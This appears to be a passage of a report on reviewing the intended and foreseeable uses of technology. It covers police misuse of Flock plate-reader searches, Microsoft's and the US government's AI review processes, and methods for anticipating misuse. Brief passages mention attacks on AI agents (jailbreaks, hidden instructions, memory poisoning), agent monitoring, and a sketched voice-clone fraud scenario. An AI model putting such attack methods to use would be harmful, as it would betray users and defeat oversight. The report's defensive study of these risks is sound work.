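The researchers couldn't establish how the Border Patrol had gained access to the cameras of those ten departments. Flock might have given it access, or the departments might have ticked the nationwide box without realising what it allowed. The records the researchers received did not show whether anyone had ticked it.

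Flock was partly responsible. Langley had denied that the company had federal contracts, but in August 2025 it admitted to trial programmes with two federal agencies, the Border Patrol's parent agency and Homeland Security Investigations. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that Flock has since ended both trials and shut federal agencies out of statewide and nationwide searches. An audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving the border agency access to Illinois data, according to the Police Accountability Board of Berkeley, California (2026).

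Flock also points out that ICE has no direct access to its system, but ICE can still ask a friendly officer to search it. In the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026), a Florida state trooper describes taking calls from ICE agents, checking that they have a warrant for the person, and then looking up where the person usually drives. This is lawful in Florida. If such a search also covers cameras in a state that forbids it, the camera owner's rule doesn't prevent it, because the person searching is not bound by that rule. In a similar case in 2025, a Texas sheriff's deputy searched some 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had an abortion, including cameras in two towns in Washington State, which is committed to protecting access to abortion.

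A department can break its own rule by the way it configures its cameras. Police in Sparks, Nevada, publicly list immigration enforcement as a prohibited use of their cameras, but EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) found that the department had subscribed to a hot list of "immigration violators" that only ICE compiles. Its officers therefore receive an alert when a listed car passes a camera.

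The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has done the broadest work on the logs. EFF used public records requests to obtain records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025, then checked the stated reasons for words connected with protests. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of such searches, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. Some departments prohibit the use of plate readers to monitor lawful protest, but a log entry usually doesn't show whether an officer was monitoring a march or investigating a crime at one, though a few entries clearly concerned threats against the protesters. The method also misses any protest-related search for which the officer gave a different reason.

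In a later analysis, EFF found searches for noise complaints and for background checks on job applicants. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the school district. These made up more than half of all their searches. The school system defends the practice, saying that families lie about their addresses to get school places. Some of these searches covered more than 5,800 camera networks across the country, and probably few of the towns that own the cameras expected them to be used for school admissions in Georgia.

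### Why the stated reason didn't work

Flock's software asks officers for a reason before each search. This should tie the search to an approved purpose and give supervisors something to check, but it did little in Norfolk, Virginia. In the lawsuit against the city, the Institute for Justice obtained records of 230,000 searches over two years and found that nearly a third gave the reason as "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

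The software accepted whatever the officer typed as the reason for a search. An officer looking for a burglar and an officer following his wife could both write "inv", and a supervisor reading the log could tell them apart only by asking each which investigation he meant. Norfolk's officers made about 315 searches a day. The Institute for Justice (2026) said the lawsuit had also shown what happens when search auditors are short-staffed.

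Police outside Norfolk also gave vague reasons for searches. EFF found words such as "investigation" or "query" in about 20% of the searches it reviewed nationally. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% had a link to a criminal case. Officers can also give a false reason that sounds specific. A Wisconsin officer charged with misconduct allegedly labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks.

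Many departments apparently weren't reading the logs. When the University of Washington researchers asked the city of Sedro-Woolley for its two monthly reports, it replied that no records existed because it had never run them. Five other cities refused to release the report on outside searches, arguing that it was not a public record because their staff had not reviewed it.

In June 2025 Flock added a word filter to the field for search reasons, to block searches that state law prohibits, such as abortion-related searches of Illinois cameras. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's critique *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), officers soon learned that they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose a type of offence from a menu, according to Colwell's *Update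 to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, a letter from a company executive. A council member in Santa Cruz, California, worried that officers would choose any offence that sounded acceptable. Her city cancelled its contract with Flock in January 2026.

A word filter stops only the officers who state a forbidden purpose honestly. It may also make the remaining misuse harder to find, since researchers discovered the immigration searches through the words "ICE" or "immigration" that officers had typed. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) explains that the system does not log a blocked search on the cameras it protects, so their owner may never learn that someone tried. The logs did little to prevent searches, but they have been valuable as evidence. They gave the Georgia chief's former girlfriend a record of what he had done, and they have helped prosecutors charge other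 officers.

### The August 2026 changes

On 13 August 2026, eleven days after the Post published its investigation, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that several optional controls would become compulsory. Police customers have until 1 January 2027 to adopt them, according to the Associated Press report *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

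The most promising safeguard is Audit Assistance, a tool that Flock introduced in April 2026. It reports unusual search patterns to an administrator in the police department. These include repeated searches for one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night and, as Techlicious reports, searches for the same plate under several case numbers. The tool can therefore catch an officer who gives a plausible reason for every search. Police in Savannah, Georgia, said they fired six employees over misuse that the tool had flagged. About a third of Flock's police customers had adopted it by August, and all of them must now use it.

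Flock also plans to lock out any user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed the searches. Langley presented this as a firm commitment, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), also a reprint from the Post, reported that Flock was still considering it. In some small towns the administrator is the police chief, so a chief who misused the system would receive the report on his own searches.

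Officers will also have to enter a case code, which links each search to a file in the department's own records. They can skip this in an emergency, but an administrator will then have to review the search. A case code gives a supervisor something definite to check, unlike an entry such as "inv". But an officer could enter the code of a real case that has nothing to do with the plate, and someone would have to open the file to notice.

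A third measure lets the owner of the cameras choose which offences outsiders can give as grounds for a search. A city could allow searches for stolen cars and violent crime but refuse searches for immigration enforcement. This addresses the agencies' searches more directly than anything else in the announcement. It still relies on the person searching to name the offence truthfully, and the ACLU points out that officers got round the earlier filters by not doing so.

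Finally, Flock cut the standard period for keeping plate records from 30 days to seven. Deletion doesn't depend on officers' honesty, because nobody can search deleted records. It would limit an officer to the past week of someone's movements, although an officer who searched every day could still follow that person indefinitely. Flock found that when police searched without a full plate number, they did so within a week of the scan over 90% of the time, so the shorter period should do little to hinder those searches. However, seven days is only the default. Existing customers keep their current periods, and a department can extend its own to as much as a year with approval from an elected official or governing body. Police can also preserve records as evidence for a particular case. The ACLU called the change a possible step in the right direction, provided that police preserve only relevant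 evidence and not everything a search returns.

The ACLU's strongest objection is to the audit tool. Flock cites the recent arrests as proof that the tool works, but without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether it catches 95% of them or 5%. Flock keeps its criteria secret so that officers can't evade them. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but an independent tester could still examine the tool in confidence.

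The Institute for Justice and EFF want police to get a warrant, so that a judge rather than another officer decides whether a search is justified. A warrant requirement would stop most searches for private reasons, since few officers would lie to a judge about a crime to track an ex-wife. A former police commander told the Post that it could also delay the response to an active threat, when police need to find a car within minutes. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) proposes requiring a warrant to search past records for particular vehicles, which would not obviously prevent a live alert for a stolen car.

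The police have a serious case for keeping the cameras. Flock says that they help with more than a million criminal investigations a year, and that in July 2026 they detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. Police also used them in the search for the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. The totals are the company's own, and they don't show how many of these cases police would have solved without the cameras. Even if the true benefit is much smaller, police in a city that removes its cameras will probably find fewer stolen cars and missing people.

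### A risk that people in policing already knew

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that "anyone with policing experience could have reasonably foreseen" officers searching out of curiosity or for private reasons. Officers had already done the same with older police databases, including one run by the FBI.

Flock had foreseen at least some of the misuse. Its contracts limited searches to investigations of crime, its software logged every search, and Langley told the Post that some misuse was inevitable. In July 2025 the company also offered departments a better safeguard, a case-number requirement, but made it optional. Langley said that year that he didn't think it was Flock's job to "police the police". In August 2026 he said he had expected local lawmakers to make the optional controls compulsory, and they hadn't. A use-case review that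 only listed stalking by officers as a risk would have added little to what Flock already knew. The company needed to decide whether a department could buy the cameras and leave the safeguards off.

Governments have begun to make some of these decisions themselves. In late September 2026, Missouri's governor ordered police to state a legitimate purpose for each search, audit their searches every month and delete records within 30 days unless they are needed for an active investigation. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) also describes a bill in Wyoming that would give police three minutes to delete the record of any car that is neither relevant to an investigation nor breaking a law.

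Penalties for misuse still vary by state, and at least eight states have made misuse a crime. In September 2026, police in San Jose, California, said they had fired an officer for tracking a woman and telling his cousin, whom she had accused of domestic violence, where she was. Prosecutors did not charge the officer, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches doesn't cover plate-reader data. Idaho's attorney general gave a similar reason for not prosecuting a former sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car.

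New cases were still appearing in December. On 1 December, DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a campaign group's digest of headlines, listed the arrest of an Indiana state trooper over misuse of plate-reader technology. It also listed a report that Denver officials were considering whether police should need a warrant to search the data. None of Flock's changes requires a warrant.

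## How a use-case review works

A use-case review usually starts with a form in which the team that wants to build or sell a system describes what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what else people might do with it. Depending on the answers, specialists may examine the proposal more closely. The reviewers then approve the project, approve it with conditions or refuse it, and the team has to update the form if the use changes later.

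Microsoft is a useful example because it has published its blank form, a guide to filling it in and some figures. In its *Responsible AI Standard*, Microsoft (2022) told teams to complete the form early in the design of every AI system and to get approval before development started. The company has since rewritten the Standard, so staff may now use a somewhat different form.

Suppose a small company plans a service that clones the voices of audiobook narrators. A narrator records an hour of speech, and the software can then read any text aloud in that voice. Publishers save studio time, and narrators earn a fee for books they don't have to record. The company uses Microsoft's form to review the service before launch.

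### Describing the system and its purpose

In the published form, Microsoft (2022) defines an intended use as a description of who will use the system, for what task, and where. It warns teams not to confuse this with a feature. "Reads text aloud in a chosen voice" is a feature of the cloning service. The intended use would be something like "staff at audiobook publishers use our website to produce a book in the voice of a narrator who has agreed to that book". Reviewers can then compare other uses with this description. For example, making an advertisement in the narrator's voice fits the feature but not the intended use.

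For each intended use, the team explains why the system suits the task, rates how complex the task and setting are, and describes how closely people will supervise the system.

The reviewers therefore depend on what the team tells them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's IT department, says that engineers register their system in an internal tool and that their answers determine which checks follow. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees now answer a few factual questions, and the tool assigns the requirements automatically. Factual questions leave a team less room for optimism than a question about how risky its own product is, and Microsoft has added quality checks. But if the cloning team never mentions that customers can upload recordings from elsewhere, a reviewer may not think to ask.

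A copy of the form completed in New Zealand shows that answers can be wrong without any sign of bad faith. In 2024 Callaghan Innovation, a government agency, worked with Microsoft on a pilot chatbot that would answer questions about public services. In *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland listed one intended use, covering anyone in New Zealand looking for answers from government websites. They rated the chatbot's setting as "simple", although the form's example of a simple setting is a controlled research environment and this chatbot would be open to the public. They also wrote that it would produce no audio, but they had listed spoken English among the plans for the upcoming release.

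The released copy may be a draft. A careful reviewer could have spotted both problems by reading the form, but an omission is harder to spot because nothing on the page contradicts it.

### Listing the people affected

The team next lists the people each intended use could affect, with the likely benefits and harms for each group. The list should include people who never use the system. For example, Microsoft notes in its guide to the form that the general public may count as stakeholders in a system that generates spoken announcements for public spaces.

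The voice-cloning company would first consider publishers and narrators. It should also consider listeners, who may not realise that the narrator never read the book, and narrators who refuse to have their voices cloned and lose work to those who agree. The team can identify all these people by thinking about the service working as planned.

The victims of misuse are easier to miss. Suppose a stranger copies a woman's voice from a podcast and uses it to call her father. Neither she nor her father has any connection with audiobooks. Later in Microsoft's form, the team considers how misuse could hurt "each stakeholder". If the team relies on the list it has already made, it will consider publishers and narrators but may overlook the father. It should return to the list after thinking about misuse.

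### Listing other foreseeable uses

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines three categories of uses that need attention. One is unsupported uses, which are reasonably foreseeable uses that the company did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. For example, a team may have built software to read handwriting without testing whether it can tell a genuine signature from a forged one. Calling signature checks "unsupported" warns the customer but does not stop the software from accepting a signature.

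Restricted uses are subject to specific limits, usually on development or deployment. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, the central team in charge of these policies, maintains the list of restricted uses. A restriction may be a condition or a ban. For instance, Microsoft does not allow any restricted use when it deploys another company's AI application.

Sensitive uses are those that could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. A team must report a sensitive use to the Office of Responsible AI, but the use can go ahead after a review. Many sensitive uses are legitimate, such as helping a hospital decide which patients to see first.

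The form has a separate heading for misuse, whether intentional or not. To help teams start, Microsoft suggests that they think like a hacker, consider what a non-expert might assume about the system, and imagine a very negative news story about it. In one of its examples, a website owner works out what triggers the warnings from a tool that blocks suspicious sites, then makes them appear on a competitor's site. More systematic techniques exist for finding such cases, but the cloning company would come up with several entries using these simple prompts alone.

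| Possible use of the cloning service | Why the company could expect it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher uses a narrator's voice for an advertisement, or for a book she turned down | The publisher already has an account and access to the voice | The narrator approves each script before the software reads it |
| A customer uploads a podcast clip to clone someone who hasn't agreed | Recordings of many people are easy to find online | The speaker must read out randomly chosen sentences before the software clones the voice |
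| A fraudster uses a cloned voice to ask a victim's relatives for money | Criminals already use cloned voices this way | The company accepts only publishers whose identity it has checked, and offers no live speech |
| A person who is losing their speech to illness wants to keep their own voice | The software needs only a recording, whatever the speaker's reason for making it | The company offers a separate route with the same consent check |

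The last use is unintended but beneficial, and Microsoft's form has no separate heading for such uses. Its "unsupported" heading covers both uses that nobody has tested and uses that customers should avoid, so a hurried team could block the patient's use as well as the fraudster's.

### Triggers for closer scrutiny

A large company can't examine every product in depth, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. Microsoft sends any proposal that meets at least one of three triggers to its Sensitive Uses programme. The first is a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to credit, education, employment or healthcare. The second is significant physical or psychological injury. The third is a threat to human rights, for example from cameras in public places that could restrict people's right to assemble.

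The triggers apply to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Daniel Kluttz, whose team runs the programme, said on Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* podcast that product teams have to consider both while still planning a system's design.

The cloning service's intended use arguably meets only the trigger for life opportunities, because cloning could take work away from some narrators. Its foreseeable misuse also meets the trigger for injury, because a parent who hears what sounds like their kidnapped child could suffer serious psychological harm. Considering misuse therefore gives the company a reason to bring in someone who knows how phone scams work, when it might otherwise have consulted only a lawyer about narrators' contracts.

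Read literally, triggers this broad would send nearly everything to the specialists, because somebody could foreseeably use almost any general-purpose model to hurt another person. Kluttz said that his office therefore triages the reports. It works with the product team and with "Responsible AI Champs", employees elsewhere in the company who have training in its AI policies, to decide whether a project belongs in the programme. If it does, they work out requirements for that use. They look more closely at new kinds of risk than at variations on familiar ones. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the people doing the triage.

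### The decision

In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at Stanford University that the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. "Anytime they pulled anyone over, they wanted to run a face scan," Claims Journal (2019) quotes him as saying. Microsoft had concluded that police would stop and question innocent women and members of minorities disproportionately often, because developers had trained the software mostly on pictures of white men. According to GeekWire, Microsoft also refused to let a city in another country use the software on cameras in public spaces, but was willing to supply an American prison.

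Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same case, but doesn't name the agency or state. The agency proposed three uses: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three. A Responsible AI Champ gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the sales team, then passed the case to a group of experts from Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI.

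The experts decided on each use separately. They rejected using the software at traffic stops because the technology wasn't mature enough to prevent serious harm when it made mistakes, and the agency dropped the idea. They allowed a trial inside the prison on the condition that people kept control over the system, the agency trained its staff and exchanged feedback with Microsoft, and the agency came back before using the software for anything else.

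Deciding on each use separately was sensible, because the same software can be tolerable in one place and dangerous in another. The case also shows that the review could cost Microsoft a sale. The case is weaker evidence that a review can prevent unintended use, because the agency had openly said what it wanted. If the agency had asked only for the prison system and later moved the software into patrol cars, Microsoft would have had to rely largely on the agency's promise to come back for another review.

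Microsoft refused mainly because of errors, a reason that weakens as face recognition becomes more accurate. A system that correctly identified every driver would still let police run a check on everyone they stopped. Microsoft seems to have recognised that accuracy was only part of the problem. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the review helped convince the company that society needed to discuss face recognition and pass laws on it. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) reports that Smith said in June 2020 that the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

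Everyone who made these decisions worked for the company that stood to make the sale. According to the training page, Microsoft's senior leadership had the final say on novel, high-impact cases. But inside reviewers can see a product long before the public does and can get its design changed while that is still cheap. Outside critics often get involved when customers already depend on the product.

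Microsoft has some checks on this conflict of interest. The Office of Responsible AI reports to the board of directors, and the company recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. It also worked with ten outside firms on general risk assessment and testing in the year to mid-2026. These firms can find problems, but that does not in itself give them the power to stop a release.

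The conflict is most serious when the misuse would bring in money. The cloning company could attract far more customers if it let anyone clone a voice from a short clip. Its reviewer should refuse that version and approve the one for publishers, on the conditions in the table. Microsoft imposed similar conditions on its voice-cloning product, Custom Neural Voice. Biometric Update reports that Microsoft limited who could buy the service, required the speaker's consent, and added technical checks to make sure the speaker took an active part. If the head of the cloning company overrules its reviewer, the public will probably never hear about it.

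The conditions must also be compulsory. A voice-cloning company that let each publisher decide whether narrators approve their scripts would repeat the mistake Flock made by leaving case numbers optional.

### What Microsoft's figures leave out

Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses programme has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of that year's submissions concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and act through other software, or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft was building for a particular customer, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences. In the same year, the company conducted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features.

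These figures show that employees use the process and that its workload has grown. They don't include how many proposals the reviewers refused, how many they approved with conditions, or how many a team withdrew after talking with them. The training page says only that reviewers have "at times" advised teams not to proceed.

A refusal rate would help, but it would be hard to interpret. A rate of 1% could mean that reviewers are too lenient, or that employees have learned not to propose the worst ideas. It would be more useful to know how often customers misused a system that had passed review, and whether the reviewers had foreseen that misuse. The number of submissions doesn't show either. It was journalists, for example, who revealed that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud services for mass surveillance.

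Microsoft publishes some figures on problems people report after release. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Malicious use was among the most frequent subjects. But these totals don't connect the reports to earlier reviews, so they can't show whether a review missed something. Like the public incident databases, they also leave out misuse that nobody notices or reports.

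### When the use changes

Under the 2022 rules, a team had to update and review its form at least once a year, whenever it added an intended use, and before each new stage of release. If evidence showed that a system didn't suit one of its intended uses, the team had to fix the problem, discontinue the system, or stop advertising that use and warn customers.

Apart from the yearly check, these reviews are triggered by something the provider does, so a customer can put an unchanged product to a new use without triggering one. When school police in Georgia began using Flock's number-plate cameras to check where pupils lived, Flock did not have to release a new feature. A provider with Microsoft's rules might not have considered that use until the next yearly review, and then only if someone had told it.

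Agents make the timing even harder. Suppose the cloning company adds an agent six months after launch that answers listeners' questions by phone in the narrator's voice. This is a new intended use, so the rules require a new review. A competent reviewer would notice that live speech removes one of the original protections against fraud. The company might then limit the agent to incoming calls about a particular book.

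Then a publisher connects the agent to its customer list and payment system. The agent can now look up what someone has bought, remember earlier conversations and take payments, in a voice the listener knows and perhaps trusts. The cloning company has released nothing new, and each connection may look reasonable on its own, but the form on file still describes an agent that answers questions about books.

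Microsoft accepts much of this criticism. It writes that assessing individual models at one point in time works less well for agents, because the risk increasingly depends on how customers combine tools, permissions and memory. In 2026 it described a shift from such assessments towards "continuous governance", in which it keeps monitoring and controlling systems after release.

The rewritten Standard has core requirements for all AI models, platforms and applications, and additional ones for particular cases, such as agents. Microsoft can update the requirements for agents as new risks appear. A new chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys, and teams must assess reasonably foreseeable misuse of these too. Microsoft is also building software that gives each agent an identity, limits which tools and data it may use, records its actions and lets an administrator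 block it.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other office work. It went through a Sensitive Use review because it could act on a user's behalf. The main risks the reviewers identified were jailbreaks, hidden instructions in outside content, harmful output and inaccuracy. Cowork can use only the data and functions its user can already access. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

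Most of these measures deal with attacks and failures. Asking for approval protects users from an agent that misunderstands them, but not other people whom the user might harm. A manager who wants a secret file on an employee will approve each step. Microsoft anticipated something close to this, since Cowork refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. The manager might still get much of the same information by asking for a summary of every email the employee sent after six o'clock.

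Continuous monitoring should still do better than a yearly form. Flock's audit tool, for instance, can flag an officer who repeatedly searches for one plate, which no review before launch could have done. But someone has to decide what the monitoring should look for. Most of the examples in Microsoft's account of its new detection system for Copilot logs are attacks, such as jailbreaks and attempts to plant false information in an agent's memory. A manager's polite request for a summary would resemble thousands of legitimate ones. The people who design the monitoring can use a good review to learn which misuses to expect.

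### How the US government reviews its own uses

The American government has a comparable process for the AI systems its agencies use. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration version. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the intended purpose, expected benefits, data and possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment.

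The agency must also monitor the system, train the people who operate it, keep a human accountable and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to apply these rules to high-impact systems they were already using. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing.

The OMB definition depends on what officials do with an output, so it suits cases where a deployer starts giving a score more weight. A risk score used only to help choose a training course might not count as high-impact, but the same score would count if officials began using it to decide whom to release. An agency could still argue that its officials made the decision and that the score was one factor. Microsoft's triggers are broader in one respect, because they explicitly cover foreseeable misuse, while the OMB definition concerns the agency's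 actual use of the output.

Federal reviewers don't earn money from a sale, but they may work for managers who have already promised results from the system. Agencies deploy the system themselves, so they should at least know more than its provider about how their staff use it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation. The framework has four parts, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and Microsoft organises its own process around them. Map comes closest to a use-case review. An organisation first sets out the system's intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses, users, setting and relevant laws. It then describes what the system can do and how people will oversee it, identifies risks from other companies' components, and estimates how likely and how serious each effect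 would be. By the end, it should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

NIST also recommends basing these estimates on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of people outside the development team. This makes the review less dependent on what the team declares. The cloning company would find reports of voice scams within minutes, and a few narrators could probably tell it which clauses publishers already try to slip into their contracts. However, the framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't check whether an organisation that claims to follow it has done any of this.

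The federal process is more open than Microsoft's because most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI use cases and update it every year. This practice began with an executive order in December 2020. The inventory omits some uses, notably in national security, but a journalist or a member of Congress can read what an agency says a system is for and compare that with what its staff do. Nobody outside Microsoft can do this for most of its 1,900 submissions. However, the inventory records only what an agency declares, so a plate-reader system would appear as a tool for investigating crime even if some officers were using it to follow their former partners.

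## Methods for foreseeing uses nobody proposed

A review form such as Microsoft's has a heading for foreseeable misuse, but the team still has to work out what those misuses might be. The team can write out how a particular person would misuse the system, ask a language model for ideas, look up what went wrong with similar products, let testers try to cause harm, or talk to people the system might affect. Researchers have tested some of these methods, mostly by checking whether they produce more ideas or ideas that look better, which is much easier to measure than whether the predictions come true.

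### Misuse cases

Software designers have long described what a program should do in use cases, which are short, step-by-step accounts of how a user reaches a goal. In 1999 John McDermott and Chris Fox adapted the idea for security work. Their "abuse case" describes an interaction with a system that ends in harm, along with the skills, resources and aims of the person responsible. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed the very similar misuse case and described it in a 2005 paper. They drew misuse cases on the same diagram as ordinary use cases, with arrows showing which use each one threatens and which safeguard would counter it.

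To write a misuse case, a team needs a description of the intended use and a list of the people who could access the system. The result is a scenario specific enough to test. The imagined voice-cloning service is a good example because it already has several safeguards, including checks on publishers, consent and scripts, and the misuse case below gets past all of them.

| Part of the misuse case | Content |
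|---|---|
| Person | An employee of an approved publisher, with a login and basic audio-editing skills |
| Aim | To get money from a narrator's father |
| Steps | The employee submits a crime novel in which a character phones home after an accident and begs for money. The narrator approves it as fiction. The employee downloads the audio, cuts out the character's lines and plays them to the father over the phone. |
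| Harm | The father loses his savings, and the narrator's own voice was used to take them |
| Why the safeguards fail | The publisher, the narrator's consent and the script are all genuine |
| Possible response | The company records who downloads each file and marks the audio so that investigators can trace a clip |

This gives the engineers a requirement they can build and test: the company must be able to trace every download to a person. A vaguer entry such as "fraudster uses a cloned voice" might not have led to this requirement, because the identity check would have seemed sufficient.

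The misuse-case format helps a team describe an unintended use precisely, but someone has to think of the use first. The format also encourages the team to look for attackers, so the team can miss unintended uses by people who mean no harm, such as the judge who read Eric Loomis's risk score and the school police who used number-plate cameras to check where pupils lived. A team can write misuse cases about such people, but only if it stops assuming that the user is an attacker.

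### Guidance for building the list

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) adapts misuse cases for organisations that follow the NIST framework. Its definition covers both accidental and malicious misuse, whether by intended users or outsiders, so it would include the judge.

The team begins with beneficial uses that the company might pursue or that customers might try on their own. It can find these by brainstorming, reading trade publications and looking at how people use competitors' products. This step can change the risk assessment, because a harmless product needs stricter treatment from the start if customers are likely to put it to a more sensitive use. One example is a score designed for supervising offenders that judges might also read before sentencing.

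The team then looks for misuse cases, with help from red-teaming and public catalogues of attacks. For each one, it notes whether someone would attack the system or use it to attack someone else. The company adds the misuse cases to its ordinary risk records and considers which uses to forbid or treat as high risk. Barrett and colleagues recommend repeating the search at every major stage, from planning to shutdown, and at least once a year.

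They want product, operations, policy and ethics staff to work on both lists. Security staff join for the misuse cases, while marketing and sales staff join only for the beneficial uses. Leaving sales staff out of the misuse cases seems unwise, because they are often the first to hear what a customer really wants. For example, the Californian agency told Microsoft that it hoped to scan every driver's face while it was still trying to buy the software.

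The catalogues are another weak point. One, MITRE ATLAS, lists techniques for attacking AI systems. A team that works through it will learn how an outsider could trick a model, but not that a police officer might look up his former girlfriend. The guidance also recommends a protected channel for staff and outsiders to report misuse. This may reveal more such cases, since nobody has to imagine them in advance. Barrett and colleagues asked reviewers and test users whether the guidance was clear and practical, but the answers don't show whether teams that follow it find more misuse.

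### Asking a language model

Language models can list ideas within seconds, and researchers have built several tools that use this ability. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short description of how an organisation plans to use an AI system. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, lists the people the system could affect. The tool pairs each of them with a possible error, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant, and writes the beginning of a story about it. GPT-3 and paid online workers then finish the story by describing how the error harms that person.

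Buçinca and colleagues tried this on imagined systems for hiring, lending, diagnosing disease, moderating online content and checking employees' messages. They collected 4,113 answers from GPT-3 and 98 workers, and judged only 7% of them meaningless. For the message-checking system, GPT-3's answers and the workers' answers each covered about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, and the combined answers covered 19. Part of that gain comes from pooling more answers, but the two sources also tended to cover different kinds of harm. Nine specialists who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed. They also pointed out that, with the tool, people have to read through a very long list of harms instead of thinking them up.

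A more basic problem with using AHA! to find misuse is that its stories begin with an error, which steers people away from the harm a system can do when its output is correct. In early trials, both GPT-3 and the workers kept describing problematic uses of the system whenever the story didn't say what the organisation would do with the output. The researchers wanted descriptions of the consequences of errors, so they added wording to prevent this, such as saying that the system would notify the employee's manager. A team looking for misuse should remove that wording.

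Other methods intentionally leave out misuse. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) draws on 774 AI cases to help teams spot projects that need better performance than a model can deliver. It excludes deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography and identity theft, so a company could complete the exercise carefully and still list no misuse.

The tool described in *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what a use-case review needs. It is designed for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, the instructions they give a language model. The tool finds news reports of incidents that resemble the prompt. A language model then draws a tree of possible uses, including high-stakes uses and misuses, with the people each use would affect and the resulting harms. The user can edit and extend the tree. For a prompt that detects toxic text, Farsight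 suggested two uses that would co-opt a working detector. Personnel departments might screen job applicants with it, and hate groups might use it to find recruits.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people at Google. Each participant first listed, without help, the harms an AI email summariser could cause. They then practised on the toxic-text detector with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on modelling harms with an academic list of harm types. Finally, they listed the harms an article summariser could cause, again without help. On average, people who had practised with Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3 more. The number hardly changed for the group with the written guide. Both versions of Farsight also got people thinking about misuse more than the guide did.

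It is less clear whether the harms participants identified were more likely or more severe. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored each harm's likelihood and severity without knowing which tool the participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly, but the raters agreed little more than they would have by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Scores this noisy could easily have hidden a real change in either direction.

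In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) started from a technology rather than a product. They asked GPT-4 for uses of face recognition in 46 areas of life, such as education and social media. For each use, GPT-4 had to state the purpose, who would operate the system and whom it would affect. They then used a second prompt to sort the uses by risk under the EU's AI Act. GPT-4 produced 138 uses and labelled eight of them unrealistic.

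The 25 developers and compliance experts who took part judged the remaining uses realistic and said they rarely came across about half of them in their work. The developers thought most uses were only slightly or moderately risky for society, although GPT-4 had classed more than half as high-risk or prohibited. The study had no group working without the tool, so it can't show how many of these uses the participants would have thought of without it.

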